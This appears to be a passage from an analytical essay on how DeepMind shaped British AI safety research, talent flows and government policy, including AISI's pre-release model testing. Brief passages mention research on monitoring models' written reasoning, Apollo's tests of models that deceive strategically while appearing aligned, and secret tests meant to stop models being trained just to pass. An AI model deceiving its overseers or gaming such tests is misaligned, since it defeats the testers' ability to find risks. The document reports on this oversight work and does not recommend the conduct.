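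| Sebastian Farquhar | Master's and doctorate, Oxford | DeepMind, 2022; Oxford associate until 2025 | Technical safety |
| Iason Gabriel | Doctorate, Oxford | Taught at Oxford; DeepMind from about 2017 | Ethics and alignment |
| Samuel Albanie | Assistant professor, Cambridge | DeepMind | Technical safety |
| Henry Shevlin | Associate director of a Cambridge AI centre | DeepMind, about May 2026 | Machine consciousness |
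| Verity Harding | History degree, Oxford | Government adviser; Google, 2013; DeepMind, 2016; Cambridge, 2022 | Policy |
| Murray Shanahan | Doctorate, Cambridge, 1987 | Imperial College London; joint post with DeepMind from 2017 | AI and cognitive science |
| Phil Blunsom | Professor, Oxford | Part-time at DeepMind from 2014 | General machine learning |
| Max Jaderberg | Degree and doctorate, Oxford | Own start-up; DeepMind, 2014; then Isomorphic Labs | General machine learning |
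| Martin Engelcke | Degree and doctorate, Oxford | Research post at Oxford; later DeepMind | General machine learning |

These careers show which routes existed, but not how many people took each one. The table favours people prominent enough to have a biography online, and it omits anyone who turned DeepMind down to stay at a university. DeepMind's AGI safety team alone had far more members in 2024 than the table lists, and nobody has published a full account of where they came from or where former members went.

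*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports a much larger count that isn't specific to safety. Zeki Data, a British company, used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. Its figures may miss people who keep a low profile, and its regional figures combine Britain with the rest of Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

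### Which way did people go?

Ten of the fourteen went to DeepMind from a job or course at Oxford or Cambridge, or from a company that Oxford researchers had just founded. That number is less impressive because most of them are on the list for having a link with one of the universities. Only Harding and Ngo left DeepMind for Oxford or Cambridge, which is more informative because such a move would have qualified someone for the list just as easily.

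Harding had been DeepMind's first global head of policy and now directs a project on AI and geopolitics at Cambridge. Ngo returned only briefly. Wiblin, introducing an interview with him, says Ngo spent a year on a Cambridge doctorate comparing the development of AI with the evolution of human intelligence, then dropped it in 2021 to work on governance at OpenAI. On this evidence, DeepMind supplied the two universities with few technical safety researchers.

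Companies gained much more from DeepMind's departures. Leike also went to OpenAI. He now co-leads a safety team at Anthropic, according to *Jan Leike*, a profile by MATS, which trains safety researchers. Zeki's figures for all research staff look similar. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. All three companies have offices in London, so some of these people may have changed employer without leaving Britain. The other 40 per cent went elsewhere, possibly to universities, start-ups or government.

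The researchers who came from abroad are a better test of whether DeepMind enlarged the British pool. Four of the people in the table who work on safety or governance clearly came to Britain from elsewhere. Krakovna came to work at DeepMind, but the other three came to Oxford first. Ngo, who grew up in Vietnam and New Zealand, came to take a degree. FHI hired Leike, and it recruited Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, to build its AI governance programme. DeepMind later hired all three, which may have kept them in Britain longer.

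Ngo's career shows how hard it is to divide the credit between DeepMind and the universities. According to The Org, a company staff directory, he finished a Cambridge master's degree in 2018, was a safety intern at FHI from July to September, and joined DeepMind in October. Oxford and Cambridge trained him, FHI gave him early experience of safety research, and DeepMind gave him his first long job in the field. Without DeepMind, he might have stayed at FHI, which was expanding at the time, or moved to California three years sooner.

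### Working in two places

At least six of the fourteen held a university role while they worked at DeepMind. Leike, Farquhar and Dafoe kept research affiliations, and Blunsom and Shanahan divided their time between DeepMind and a university. In *Are Chatbots Conscious?*, the podcasters Hughes and Eisikovits describe Shevlin as both a DeepMind philosopher and associate director of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. They also call him DeepMind's first in-house philosopher, although Gabriel, who has a doctorate in political philosophy, had been there for years. In *An AI Agent Emailed a Philosopher to Ask If It Was Conscious*, Faisal (2026) dates Shevlin's appointment to around May 2026.

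Some of these affiliations involved real work. A photograph in Sandberg's history shows Leike at an AI safety discussion at FHI in January 2018, more than a year after he had joined DeepMind. Farquhar helped supervise doctoral students at Oxford with the computer scientist Yarin Gal, according to Farquhar's page on the website of OATML, Gal's research group.

Farquhar, Gal and two colleagues also published a method in *Nature* for detecting some of the false answers that language models invent. The user asks a model the same question several times and groups the answers by meaning. The score, called semantic entropy, is the sum of −p × ln(p) over all the groups, where p is each group's share of the answers. Ten differently worded answers that all name Paris form one group and score 0. Ten answers spread evenly over five cities score ln(5), or about 1.6, which suggests the model is guessing.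 The method can't catch a wrong answer that the model gives every time, because that also scores 0.

Dual roles make it hard to say which institution produced a piece of research. One example is *Discovering Agents*, which defines an agent as, roughly, a system that would behave differently if its actions affected the world differently. Gal's group lists the paper among Farquhar's publications from his time at Oxford, but his co-authors included Tom Everitt, a safety researcher at DeepMind. In a tally of papers by institution, it could count for Oxford, DeepMind or both.

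The Oxford Martin School's biography, *Allan Dafoe*, describes him as director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind and a board member of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which grew out of his Oxford programme. Dafoe has also been a CSER research affiliate at Cambridge. He brings GovAI knowledge of how an AI company makes decisions, but he also works for one of the companies it studies, which raises a question about independence.

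### Seminars, start-ups and professorships

The strongest institutional tie on safety was between DeepMind and FHI. In 2016 their researchers met every week and held a monthly seminar on technical safety that alternated between Oxford and London. At one seminar, Orseau presented his work on models of agents, and Owain Evans of FHI led a discussion of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an idea from Stuart Russell's group in California. This approach treats a person and a robot as partners with a shared goal that only the person knows at first, so the robot has to learn it from the person's actions. Orseau's paper with Armstrong on interruptions came out of the same collaboration.

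DeepMind's location mattered because people can travel between Oxford and London in about an hour. FHI also worked with MIRI in California in 2016, but through occasional long visits. Ten MIRI members flew to Oxford for a week-long workshop in May, and the two institutes ran a 22-day series of talks in Berkeley. FHI could have collaborated this way with a DeepMind based in California, but weekly meetings in person would have been impractical. It is unclear how long the seminars kept up their 2016 pace.

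DeepMind's largest early deal with Oxford came in October 2014, when Google bought two companies founded by Oxford researchers: Dark Blue Labs, which worked on human language, and Vision Factory, which worked on image recognition. The deal was unrelated to safety. The move involved seven founders and three doctoral students, according to the University of Oxford's announcement. Two of the founders joined DeepMind full-time, while Blunsom and Nando de Freitas, both professors, divided their time between the company and the university. Google also promised a seven-figure sum to two Oxford departments, along with student internships and joint lectures.

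Other money went to machine learning in general. DeepMind funded a professorship at Cambridge held by Neil Lawrence, who has still been associated with proposals that Google might dislike. ai@cam's *UK needs clearer vision on AI sovereignty* (2025), which quotes Lawrence, summarises a Cambridge report that recommended using competition policy to prevent Britain from becoming locked into dominant suppliers. At Oxford, a Google studentship partly funded Engelcke's doctorate in robotics, and he later joined DeepMind.

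These grants may have helped safety research indirectly, since the field needs people who understand machine learning. In *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (2018), Leike said that DeepMind's safety team would love to hire more people with a doctorate in machine learning or equivalent experience. But most people with such doctorates go into other work, so only a small part of this money can count as support for safety.

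A more recent tie is in philosophy. Gabriel was a fellow of an Oxford college in 2017 when a friend urged him to apply to DeepMind, according to Baird (2026) in *‘There’s this deep mystery of what, actually, is this thing?’*. He now leads DeepMind's Humanity, Ethics and Alignment Research Team and is a speaker in the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Oxford Philosophy, Law, and Politics Colloquium* for 2026–27, which is funded by the Hewlett Foundation, an American charity.

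### The complaint that DeepMind drained the universities

Shanahan worried in 2017 that the technology industry's rush to hire would cause a brain drain from universities, and he negotiated a joint post to stay at Imperial College while working for DeepMind. A few departures can do lasting damage because the university also loses the students those professors would have trained. A supervisor who takes on one doctoral student a year would train ten in a decade.

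The Oxford deal harmed the university but included an attempt to limit the harm. St Hugh's College's *Professor Blunsom part of collaboration with Google DeepMind* (2014) says that Blunsom would remain on leave from his post as the college's computer science tutor, and presents the deal as evidence that DeepMind was committed to the growth of British academia. Google's donation could pay for students and equipment, but experienced supervisors were scarce. Albanie's move was, at least formally, a bigger loss to Cambridge than Blunsom's was to Oxford, because his MATS website profile lists his Cambridge assistant professorship as a previous job.

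DeepMind was once a large enough recruiter for such hiring to matter a great deal. Zeki estimates that it made 49 per cent of the research and advanced-engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, apparently as a share of hiring by the ten companies Zeki tracked. By 2025–26 its share had fallen to 18.6 per cent, so universities now risk losing more researchers to its competitors than to DeepMind. Zeki found that hiring across the sector grew by 23 per cent a year. If hiring in the region grew at the same rate, DeepMind hired about 30 per cent fewer people there in 2025–26 than three years earlier.

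Former academics at DeepMind may also contribute less to public knowledge than they used to. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically important papers about generative AI and made it harder to publish work that exposed weaknesses in its products. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing. Limits on publishing weaknesses could be particularly awkward for safety researchers, who look for them, but DeepMind's safety team has continued to publish a good deal.

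### Non-compete clauses

Non-compete clauses in DeepMind's contracts may also have slowed its researchers' moves to other British organisations. These clauses restrict a former employee's freedom to join or start a competing business (Department for Business and Trade, 2025). Around 5 million employees in Great Britain have one, typically lasting about six months, according to Boys & Maughan's *Government Seeks Views on Reform of Non-Compete Clauses*. In April 2025, the press reported that DeepMind's clauses lasted up to a year for some staff in Britain.

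Non-compete clauses are one way in which being in London rather than San Francisco directly affects DeepMind's researchers. California makes almost all such clauses void, so a researcher there can leave one AI company and start at another within days. In London, a long clause can help keep a safety team together, but it also delays anyone who wants to start a rival company or join a competitor's safety team, and a year is a long time to be away from a field that changes every month. Still, a large share of DeepMind's leavers have joined Anthropic, which suggests that the clauses mostly delay such moves rather than prevent them.

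Universities and government bodies don't usually compete with Google, so the clauses should still let researchers move to them. The clauses could even help British universities, if researchers went there while waiting to join another company. Ngo's year at Cambridge between DeepMind and OpenAI slightly resembles this pattern, but he has said that he left DeepMind to return to philosophy. None of the other careers in the table fits the pattern.

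Between November 2025 and February 2026, the government asked for views on reforming non-compete clauses. One option, described in Hausfeld's *Rethinking non-compete clauses*, would ban them for workers below a certain salary and limit the rest to three months. AI researchers would probably earn too much to benefit from the ban, but the limit would shorten a year-long clause by nine months.

### Jobs that universities did not offer

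British universities were hiring some safety researchers in 2016, so the usual reply to complaints about a brain drain, that DeepMind gave these researchers jobs when universities did not, is only partly true for that year. FHI had just hired Leike when he left, and it grew by a third that year, to about 24 people, including associates and support staff. It had about 40 staff shortly before the pandemic. FHI could hardly have grown so fast while DeepMind's London safety team was recruiting if it had been losing many of its researchers to DeepMind.

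The reply is much stronger after 2020, when Oxford's philosophy faculty stopped FHI from hiring and raising funds. FHI had plenty of money by then. Sandberg writes that much of Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant went unspent because the faculty limited hiring. Lead researchers and many junior ones left. The faculty then declined to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed in April 2024. In its closing statement, FHI noted that AI companies, government agencies and non-profits had taken up topics that once had an insecure place in a single philosophy department.

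DeepMind therefore seems to have done little harm to British safety research by hiring from universities. A researcher who moves from Oxford to London still works in Britain, and the move adds to British safety research if they had mainly worked on something else. Farquhar is a plausible example, since most of his earlier Oxford papers were about making neural networks more efficient or better at estimating their own uncertainty, and he now works on AGI alignment, according to his MATS profile. The claim that DeepMind's hiring did harm is more convincing for machine learning in general, where the universities already had strong groups and lost professors from them.

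Researchers could escape a university's rules without joining DeepMind. Dafoe's governance programme, by then FHI's largest team, left Oxford in 2021 and continued as GovAI, an independent non-profit. Governance researchers could do this fairly easily because they mainly need salaries and office space. Technical researchers who wanted to experiment on the most advanced models had fewer alternatives to a job at DeepMind.

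## Did DeepMind turn the British government towards AI safety?

From November 2023, researchers in London who wanted to test the most advanced AI models could work for the British government instead of DeepMind. The government's new AI Safety Institute (AISI), renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, had £100 million in public funding. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from DeepMind. The company helped the government act on AI safety, but it probably wasn't the reason the government acted. Ministers had taken advice from DeepMind's founders since 2018, but they gave little attention to catastrophic risk until after OpenAI, an American company, released ChatGPT.

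### What politicians worried about before ChatGPT

Ritchie and colleagues credit companies like DeepMind with raising British concern about catastrophic risk, starting around 2012, but the first warnings they cite came two years later and from outside DeepMind. They also say regulatory discussion at the time was mostly about bias and discrimination. The clearest effect on a government that they attribute to a DeepMind system was in China, where the success of AlphaGo, which beat a world champion at Go, spurred a national AI strategy.

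AlphaGo's victory came up in the British Parliament too, but the witness who alluded to it, Stephen Muggleton, was only complaining that the program could not explain what it had done. His remark is in the Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016), which records the first session of a House of Commons inquiry into robotics and AI, on 24 May 2016, two months after the match. The chair, Nicola Blackwood, brought up Musk's warning that developing AI was like "summoning the demon", and another witness, the computer scientist Nick Jennings, replied that general AI was "an extremely long way away". When the MP Jim Dowd asked about public fear of systems that people might not be able to control, the chair of the research councils cited the accident record of driverless cars in California.

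FHI and CSER had sent the MPs joint written evidence for that session. DeepMind was not among the day's witnesses. In its report that October, the committee expressed concern about biased systems and recommended more study before any regulation.

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence looked at AI more closely and reached a similar view. The committee visited DeepMind in September 2017, according to *Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, a web page of notes on its work. Simon Beard of CSER submitted written evidence, with help from colleagues. In its report, *AI in the UK* (2018), the committee wrote that it had discussed superintelligent machines but thought the real risks and opportunities "far more mundane, yet still pressing". The visit to DeepMind evidently had not alarmed its members. It is unclear what the company told them, and a laboratory has little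 reason to dwell on extinction when it shows politicians round. The committee did propose a global summit in London on the ethical use of AI by the end of 2019, five years before the government took up the idea of a British summit.

DeepMind's founders soon had official positions from which they could have raised the alarm. In June 2018 Hassabis became an adviser to the new Office for Artificial Intelligence. The UK Government's *World-leading expert Demis Hassabis to advise new Government Office for Artificial Intelligence* describes a job concerned with skills and the economic and social potential of AI. The digital secretary, Matt Hancock, used the occasion to boast that Britain had "the world's best AI company", though Hassabis did say that Britain could make the case globally for AI's "safe and ethical deployment". A year later Suleyman joined the AI Council, a committee of more than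 20 experts on the adoption and ethical use of AI (ITV, *Government reveals experts joining new AI Council*, 2019). The two founders may have warned officials more strongly in private, but any such warnings had little visible effect on policy.

Boris Johnson, then prime minister, told the United Nations in 2019 that AI might bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators", but no policy followed immediately. In 2021 his government published a ten-year plan to make Britain "a global AI superpower". Existing regulators would oversee how people used AI, and for the time being there would be no new rules on how companies built it. In a 2022 policy paper, the government asked those regulators to focus on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks".

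The 2021 plan did propose future work on catastrophic risks in a section near the end, so somebody in government was probably worried before ChatGPT. DeepMind may have contributed to that concern. But researchers at Oxford and Cambridge had been sending evidence to Parliament since at least 2016, and are at least as likely to have prompted it.

### The spring of 2023

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a few weeks after Rishi Sunak became prime minister, and had 100 million monthly users by early 2023. In a white paper in March 2023, ministers still thought it "premature" to regulate the large models behind such products, because rules might stifle innovation. The government also announced a £100 million taskforce on these models, partly to give Britain "sovereign capabilities" in the technology. Matt Clifford, an investor who knew the heads of the leading AI companies, helped design the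 taskforce that spring. According to a TIME profile of Clifford, it was based on the government's Covid vaccine taskforce.

Several public warnings followed within weeks, none of them made on DeepMind's behalf. The Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models, and its signatories included CSER's Ó hÉigeartaigh and the British technology entrepreneur Ian Hogarth. Hinton resigned from Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI.

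On 24 May 2023, seven years after the MPs' first session, Sunak met Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. According to their joint statement, the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". The three executives agreed to work with the taskforce, which would now also develop approaches to AI safety.

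Sunak seems to have been worried before his visitors arrived. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) cites two people with knowledge of the meeting, who said he surprised the executives by turning from economic opportunities to risks and asking why they had signed a declaration that compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war. But the declaration came out on 30 May, six days after the meeting. Sunak may have seen it in advance, or the sources may have confused two conversations.

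Accounts also differ over who suggested the summit. Ritchie and colleagues write that the three executives argued that Britain could lead one. According to TIME, Sunak invited them to a summit that Britain was already planning to hold in November. The joint statement does not mention a summit. In both accounts, Hassabis is one of three visitors, and the other two ran American companies.

Sunak announced the summit in June. He also put Hogarth in charge of the taskforce and shifted its focus towards safety. The AI Council, on which Suleyman had sat, held its last meeting on 21 June, according to the UK Government's *AI Council* page.

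### Why did Britain hold the summit?

Clifford represented Sunak in the preparations for the summit, which took place at Bletchley Park at the start of November. He explained its timing to MPs a week later, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). OpenAI's GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and Clifford expected OpenAI and others to release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much. More expensive models are generally more capable, but even their makers could not predict a particular model's abilities, and almost anyone would be able to use it. Sunak therefore wanted governments to discuss the risks before the new models arrived.

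This explanation depends on OpenAI's products and industry-wide spending, and gives DeepMind no special role. Clifford spoke as Sunak's representative and had a reason to present the summit as Sunak's own idea, so his evidence does not rule out some influence from Hassabis. But Gill's assessment for the Institute for Government, *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, also treats the summit as the prime minister's gamble and mentions Hassabis among the guests.

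Officials found Hassabis's public warnings useful. In their retrospective *Our First Year*, AISI leaders Ilott and Leung recall his appeal to government to take the risks of AI seriously, alongside a warning from Britain's cyber agency. But they place his appeal around the time of the summit, which Sunak had announced months earlier.

ChatGPT explains when governments became interested in AI safety, but not why Britain moved first, because every government could see the same product. DeepMind's presence in London is evidently not enough to explain the difference, since the United States had OpenAI and Anthropic, yet its safety institute received only about a tenth of AISI's budget. DeepMind also contributed slightly to ChatGPT through its work with OpenAI on human preferences, but that influence on the British government didn't depend on DeepMind being in London.

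Ritchie and colleagues point instead to Sunak's connections in Silicon Valley, and describe a government that badly wanted economic growth and a larger role in the world after Brexit. AI safety could help with both. Just before the summit, Clifford wrote that British leadership on AI safety was already attracting talent and investment from the world's top AI companies.

Sunak said in June that he wanted Britain to be "not just the intellectual home but the geographical home" of AI safety regulation. DeepMind probably made this ambition more credible, since it would have been unconvincing in a country with no leading laboratory and no researchers in the field. DeepMind supplied the laboratory and some of the researchers, while FHI and CSER had supplied many of the ideas.

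### Access to models and staff

At the May meeting, all three companies agreed to let the taskforce test their latest models before release. Sunak announced in June that they would give "early or priority access", but officials were still working out what this meant. They first asked for the models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a neural network. The companies would not hand over their most valuable property, partly because other governments might then demand it too. Officials dropped the request when they realised they could run the tests they wanted by chatting with a model.

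The government also worried that companies might watch the tests and adjust their models to pass. The companies agreed to keep no logs of the tests, and the testers agreed not to enter classified information. Irving told TIME that testers could ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, because a model that can give detailed advice on the harmless virus can do the same for the dangerous one.

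By January 2025 AISI had tested 16 models, at least three of them before release: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two of TIME's sources said the testers found no significant new risks in Gemini Ultra. On this record, Britain had early access to one model from each company, so DeepMind's London headquarters do not seem to have brought the government better terms.

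At Bletchley, nine companies agreed that governments could test their next models for the most extreme risks before release. Clifford told the MPs that companies should not do this testing alone, because they do not know enough about the worst cyber and biological threats and because competition pushes them to release models early. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 when it had no significant competitor, and Clifford expected it to face much more pressure the next time. DeepMind's presence in London did not reduce that pressure, and its own models were part of the competition.

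The company made a larger difference through its staff. TIME reports that AISI hired well-known researchers from both DeepMind and OpenAI. Irving had worked at OpenAI in San Francisco before he joined DeepMind. If DeepMind had also been in California, the government would have had to persuade him to move to Britain as well as accept a public salary. AISI needed good technical staff because few people in the industry expected a government to test AI models competently. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said he would once have expected such a body to go "extraordinarily wrong", but found that AISI moved as quickly as a start-up.

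Some of the leadership came from outside DeepMind. Hogarth, an entrepreneur, became AISI's chair. Its later director, Henry de Zoete, was an investor and company founder who had been the prime minister's AI adviser, according to the AI Security Institute. DeepMind's people therefore mattered more to the technical work than to the decision to do it.

Having DeepMind in London may also have made the government more cautious about regulation. TIME notes that ministers have a reason not to antagonise AI companies that could expand in Britain or leave. Labour won the 2024 election after promising "binding regulation" for the handful of companies with the most powerful models, but had not introduced it by July 2025. Ritchie and colleagues think fear of losing foreign, particularly American, investment may be one reason. As a large employer with highly paid researchers in London, DeepMind would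 be an obvious company to worry about losing, though there is no public evidence that it threatened to leave.

AISI's access therefore still depends on the companies' goodwill. Irving said that it was hard to avoid having to stay on good terms with them "in a purely voluntary regime". He also thought that, at least with the access AISI had in early 2025, some of the experiments needed to rule out dangerous behaviour could be done only inside the companies. This resembles Legg's old argument for studying safety where people build AI, and it limits how far a government institute can replace a company's own safety team.

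### The agreement of December 2025

The UK Government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (December 2025) covers much more than safety. Google DeepMind will explore a version of Gemini for government departments and try to develop one that follows England's national curriculum. British scientists will get priority access to the company's scientific tools. Hassabis, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening our partnership with the UK government to support prosperity and security*, also announced an automated laboratory in Britain that would make and study hundreds of new materials a day.

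The section on security offers AISI "priority technical access" to the company's most advanced models, more information about what they can do, and joint research. Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, name three subjects for this research:

- ways to monitor the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers
- "socioaffective misalignment", in which a model follows instructions correctly but harms the user's wellbeing
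- the effects of AI on the economy, which researchers will try to predict by simulating real-world tasks and having experts score them

The first subject is the most relevant to preventing severe harm from advanced AI, and DeepMind's safety team already worked on it. The third is closer to Suleyman's old worry about jobs than to Legg's fear of extinction.

The memorandum is "voluntary, not legally binding", so Google could stop giving AISI access without breaking a contract. It lasts 36 months and creates no financial commitments. Hassabis signed it, but the party to it is Google LLC of Mountain View, California, so even this British partnership is formally with the American parent.

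In January 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked how the government would ensure that public services used AI safely and accountably under the partnership. The minister's reply, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), began by repeating almost word for word the memorandum's promise to exchange technical information.

The agreement may still be useful. DeepMind has let AISI test its most capable models since November 2023 without any legal obligation, and withdrawing access now would be embarrassing. But the promise of priority access resembles the one Sunak announced in 2023, which had still not become a legal duty after two and a half years of cooperation. The joint research is a more substantial change, because it gives government scientists a chance to work with the company's models, data and ideas as well as test finished products.

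### A watchdog in America

Seven months after signing the British agreement, Hassabis looked to the United States for stronger oversight. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he proposes a standards body modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers under federal supervision. The body would answer to the federal government but would not be an ordinary department, and the AI industry would provide most of its funding.

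The body would set benchmarks to decide which models counted as the most advanced, and exempt the rest. At first, companies would voluntarily submit their models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before a company could offer it in the American market. The body would first consult the companies about the tests, but would eventually write its own and keep them secret so that companies could not train a model just to pass.

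AISI was already testing models before release, but Hassabis does not mention it, or Britain, in the essay. Altman and Amodei also want the United States to set the terms, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), though Amodei prefers a federal agency that could block a model from its first day. CEPA, an American think tank, describes AISI as respected in both Washington and Brussels but unable to impose decisions on companies. Hassabis may think highly of AISI's work and still want a regulator that can keep a dangerous model out of Google's home market.

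## Would Britain's position have held had DeepMind been founded elsewhere?

Without DeepMind in London, Britain would probably still have more people working on AI safety than any country except the United States. But most of them would be philosophers and governance researchers, and the technical side would be much smaller than it is now.

### Britain's share of the field

The most detailed headcount is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). It lists organisations around the world and estimates how many full-time AI safety staff each has, using team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research. The author calls each final number "an intuitive guess". The lists don't give countries, so the first three rows of the table add up the entries for British organisations.

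The figures for papers come from *AI safety*, a page by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO). They cover English-language papers with at least one author at an organisation in the country.

| Measure | Britain | World | British share | DeepMind's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff, 2025 | 141 | 604 | 23% | 30 |
| Governance and other non-technical staff, 2025 | 146 | 489 | 30% | 10 |
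| Entries in the lists of organisations, 2025 | 19 | 112 | 17% | 2 |
| AI safety papers, 2019–24 | 2,471 | About 56,000 | 4% | Not shown |
| Much-cited AI safety papers, 2019–24 | 313 | About 5,500 | 6% | Not shown |

All 40 of DeepMind's staff count as British here, although some work in California. Even so, they make up only 14 per cent of Britain's 287 people. If only half work in London, the proportion falls to about 7 per cent. AISI is the largest British employer on the lists, with 75 people, and GovAI has 40, the same as DeepMind.

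These numbers could easily be far off. Readers said the figures for DeepMind and Anthropic looked low, and the author agreed that they might be. Doubling DeepMind's 40 would raise its share of the British total to about a quarter. The lists also include a 15-person group at Cambridge led by David Krueger, who has moved to Montreal.

Britain ranks only fourth in ETO's count of AI safety papers, behind the United States (21 per cent), China (12 per cent) and Germany (5 per cent), though it is third for much-cited papers. ETO must be using a broad definition of AI safety, because the roughly 1,100 people on the lists could hardly have written 56,000 papers. ETO also treats Google as an American organisation, which probably hides some of DeepMind's London work. But even if all 363 of Google's papers were British, Britain's share would rise only to about 5 per cent. So Britain is second in the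 number of people at organisations devoted to AI safety, but not on every measure.

Any percentage for Britain's share of AI safety funding would be a guess, because there seems to be no breakdown by country, DeepMind's safety budget isn't public, and much of the charitable money spent in Britain comes from American donors. Britain clearly led in government spending because of AISI's £100 million.

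Britain depends on DeepMind far more for AI research in general than for safety research. In 2023 the technology news site Verdict reported an analysis by Paul Nightingale and James W. Phillips of the 100 leading recent AI papers. Britain's share of the citations was 7.84 per cent with DeepMind and 1.86 per cent without it, so the company accounted for about three quarters of the British share. Counting only leading papers favours a company that specialises in producing them, and the result isn't directly comparable with a headcount. Still, the contrast suggests that British safety research has other sources of strength.

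The 2026 figures also cover AI in general. Business Chief's *UK Companies Lead the Way in AI Leadership* cites a Tech Nation report that ranks Britain fourth for frontier AI researchers, after the United States, China and India. Times Higher Education's *Collaborate globally to retain strength in AI research, UK urged* (2026) cites Elsevier figures showing that 26.7 per cent of British AI papers are among the most-cited tenth in the world, against an average of 18.2 per cent, but that Britain's share of all AI papers has fallen. Britain therefore seems to rank higher in safety than in AI as a whole. Some of that difference may not be real, since an author who relies on LinkedIn and English-language websites will probably miss many researchers in China.

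### Where the independent groups came from

DeepMind's effect on Britain could be much larger than its headcount suggests if it also produced the other London organisations. There is little evidence that it did in the two best-known cases.

Conjecture, a technical safety company, announced itself in 2022. It was founded by Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour, and most of the founders and early staff had come from EleutherAI, an online collective that built open-source language models. The announcement says the company is in London but gives no reason for the location. It compares Conjecture's research with that of Redwood Research and Anthropic, both in California. Investors included Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. The investment firm Plural also names Ian Hogarth as an investor. Hogarth later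 chaired the government's AI taskforce, so Conjecture and the taskforce, two important parts of London's safety community, had a direct link that did not depend on DeepMind.

One reader of Conjecture's 2022 announcement asked whether the company would allow remote work, because similar organisations expected people to come to San Francisco or London. So at least one outsider already thought of London as one of the field's two main places to work. DeepMind may have helped create that impression, since it was then the obvious London employer for technical safety researchers.

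Apollo Research, which began in London in 2023, tests whether AI models deceive people strategically, for example by appearing to share their developers' aims while pursuing others. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, earned a doctorate in machine learning at Tübingen in Germany, according to Tailscale's *Marius Hobbhahn*. He worked on AI forecasting at Epoch, a research group, before starting Apollo, according to MATS's *Marius Hobbhahn*. Neither biography mentions a job at DeepMind.

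Apollo's early premises are better evidence of why such groups chose London. Prospect's *Can we make AI safe?* describes meeting Hobbhahn at a co-working space in Whitechapel, east London. Apollo was also an early member of the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared research centre that opened in September 2023. Hobbhahn sat on LISA's advisory board, so LISA's reasons for choosing London are probably close to Apollo's.

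LISA's first reason was that London was the only city outside the Bay Area where all the major AI companies had offices, and it listed DeepMind first among them. It also wrote that many talented people in London wanted to work on AI safety but could not or would not move to California because of visas, partners, family or culture. Its other reasons were the British government's interest in AI safety, easier immigration rules than in the United States, and good transport links.

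DeepMind accounts for part of the first reason and little of the rest. DeepMind researchers Tom Everitt and Neel Nanda also gave talks at LISA, and DeepMind hired some of LISA's residents, as did Anthropic and AISI. Without DeepMind, London would have had fewer speakers and fewer jobs, but some people would still have been there because they refused to move to California.

It is harder to tell whether the other companies opened London offices because of DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic may have come partly to hire DeepMind's staff, in which case DeepMind deserves credit for most of LISA's first reason. They may also have come for the same reasons as other American technology companies, such as London's language, size and nearby universities.

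GovAI has clearer origins, since it grew out of FHI in Oxford. GovAI's 2025 annual report describes a new London office with co-working space and networking events. Former members of its programmes went on to DeepMind, AISI and the US Senate that year. DeepMind was therefore hiring people trained in an Oxford tradition, rather than supplying people to it.

### Three alternatives

The table gives the most likely result in each of three cases. In the middle case, nobody starts a comparable company in DeepMind's place.

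| | Founders start in California | DeepMind never exists | DeepMind moves to California in 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford philosophy and governance | Much the same, without weekly meetings with DeepMind | Same ideas, but less attention and probably less money | Much the same, without weekly meetings with DeepMind |
| Cambridge | CSER opens in 2012 | CSER opens in 2012 | CSER is already open |
| Technical safety in London | Very little before 2021 | Very little, and growth starts later | Very little before 2021, despite some former DeepMind staff |
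| AISI | Opens in 2023 with a weaker technical team | Opens later, if at all | Opens in 2023 with a weaker technical team |
| Apollo and Conjecture | Could still choose London, with less reason to | Start later, perhaps elsewhere | Could still choose London, with less reason to |

The Oxford and Cambridge institutes would have changed least, because their founders had already decided to study AI risk. Bostrom was already writing *Superintelligence*, and CSER's founders had their own reasons for starting it. If DeepMind had been in California, Oxford might have kept a few researchers longer. Leike, for instance, was able to move from FHI to DeepMind in 2016 without leaving the country.

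Technical safety research in London would have changed most, and the date of the move would hardly have mattered. DeepMind had no known safety team before 2016, so if it had moved in 2014, London would have lost almost all the safety research the company later did there. The machine-learning researchers who stayed behind would have been valuable to British universities and start-ups, but few of them were working on safety.

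Some of the people DeepMind hired in London would have gone to California instead. Others would not have moved, for the family and visa reasons that LISA describes, and many of them would have taken ordinary software or finance jobs. British safety research would have lost both groups, though only the first would have helped the field elsewhere.

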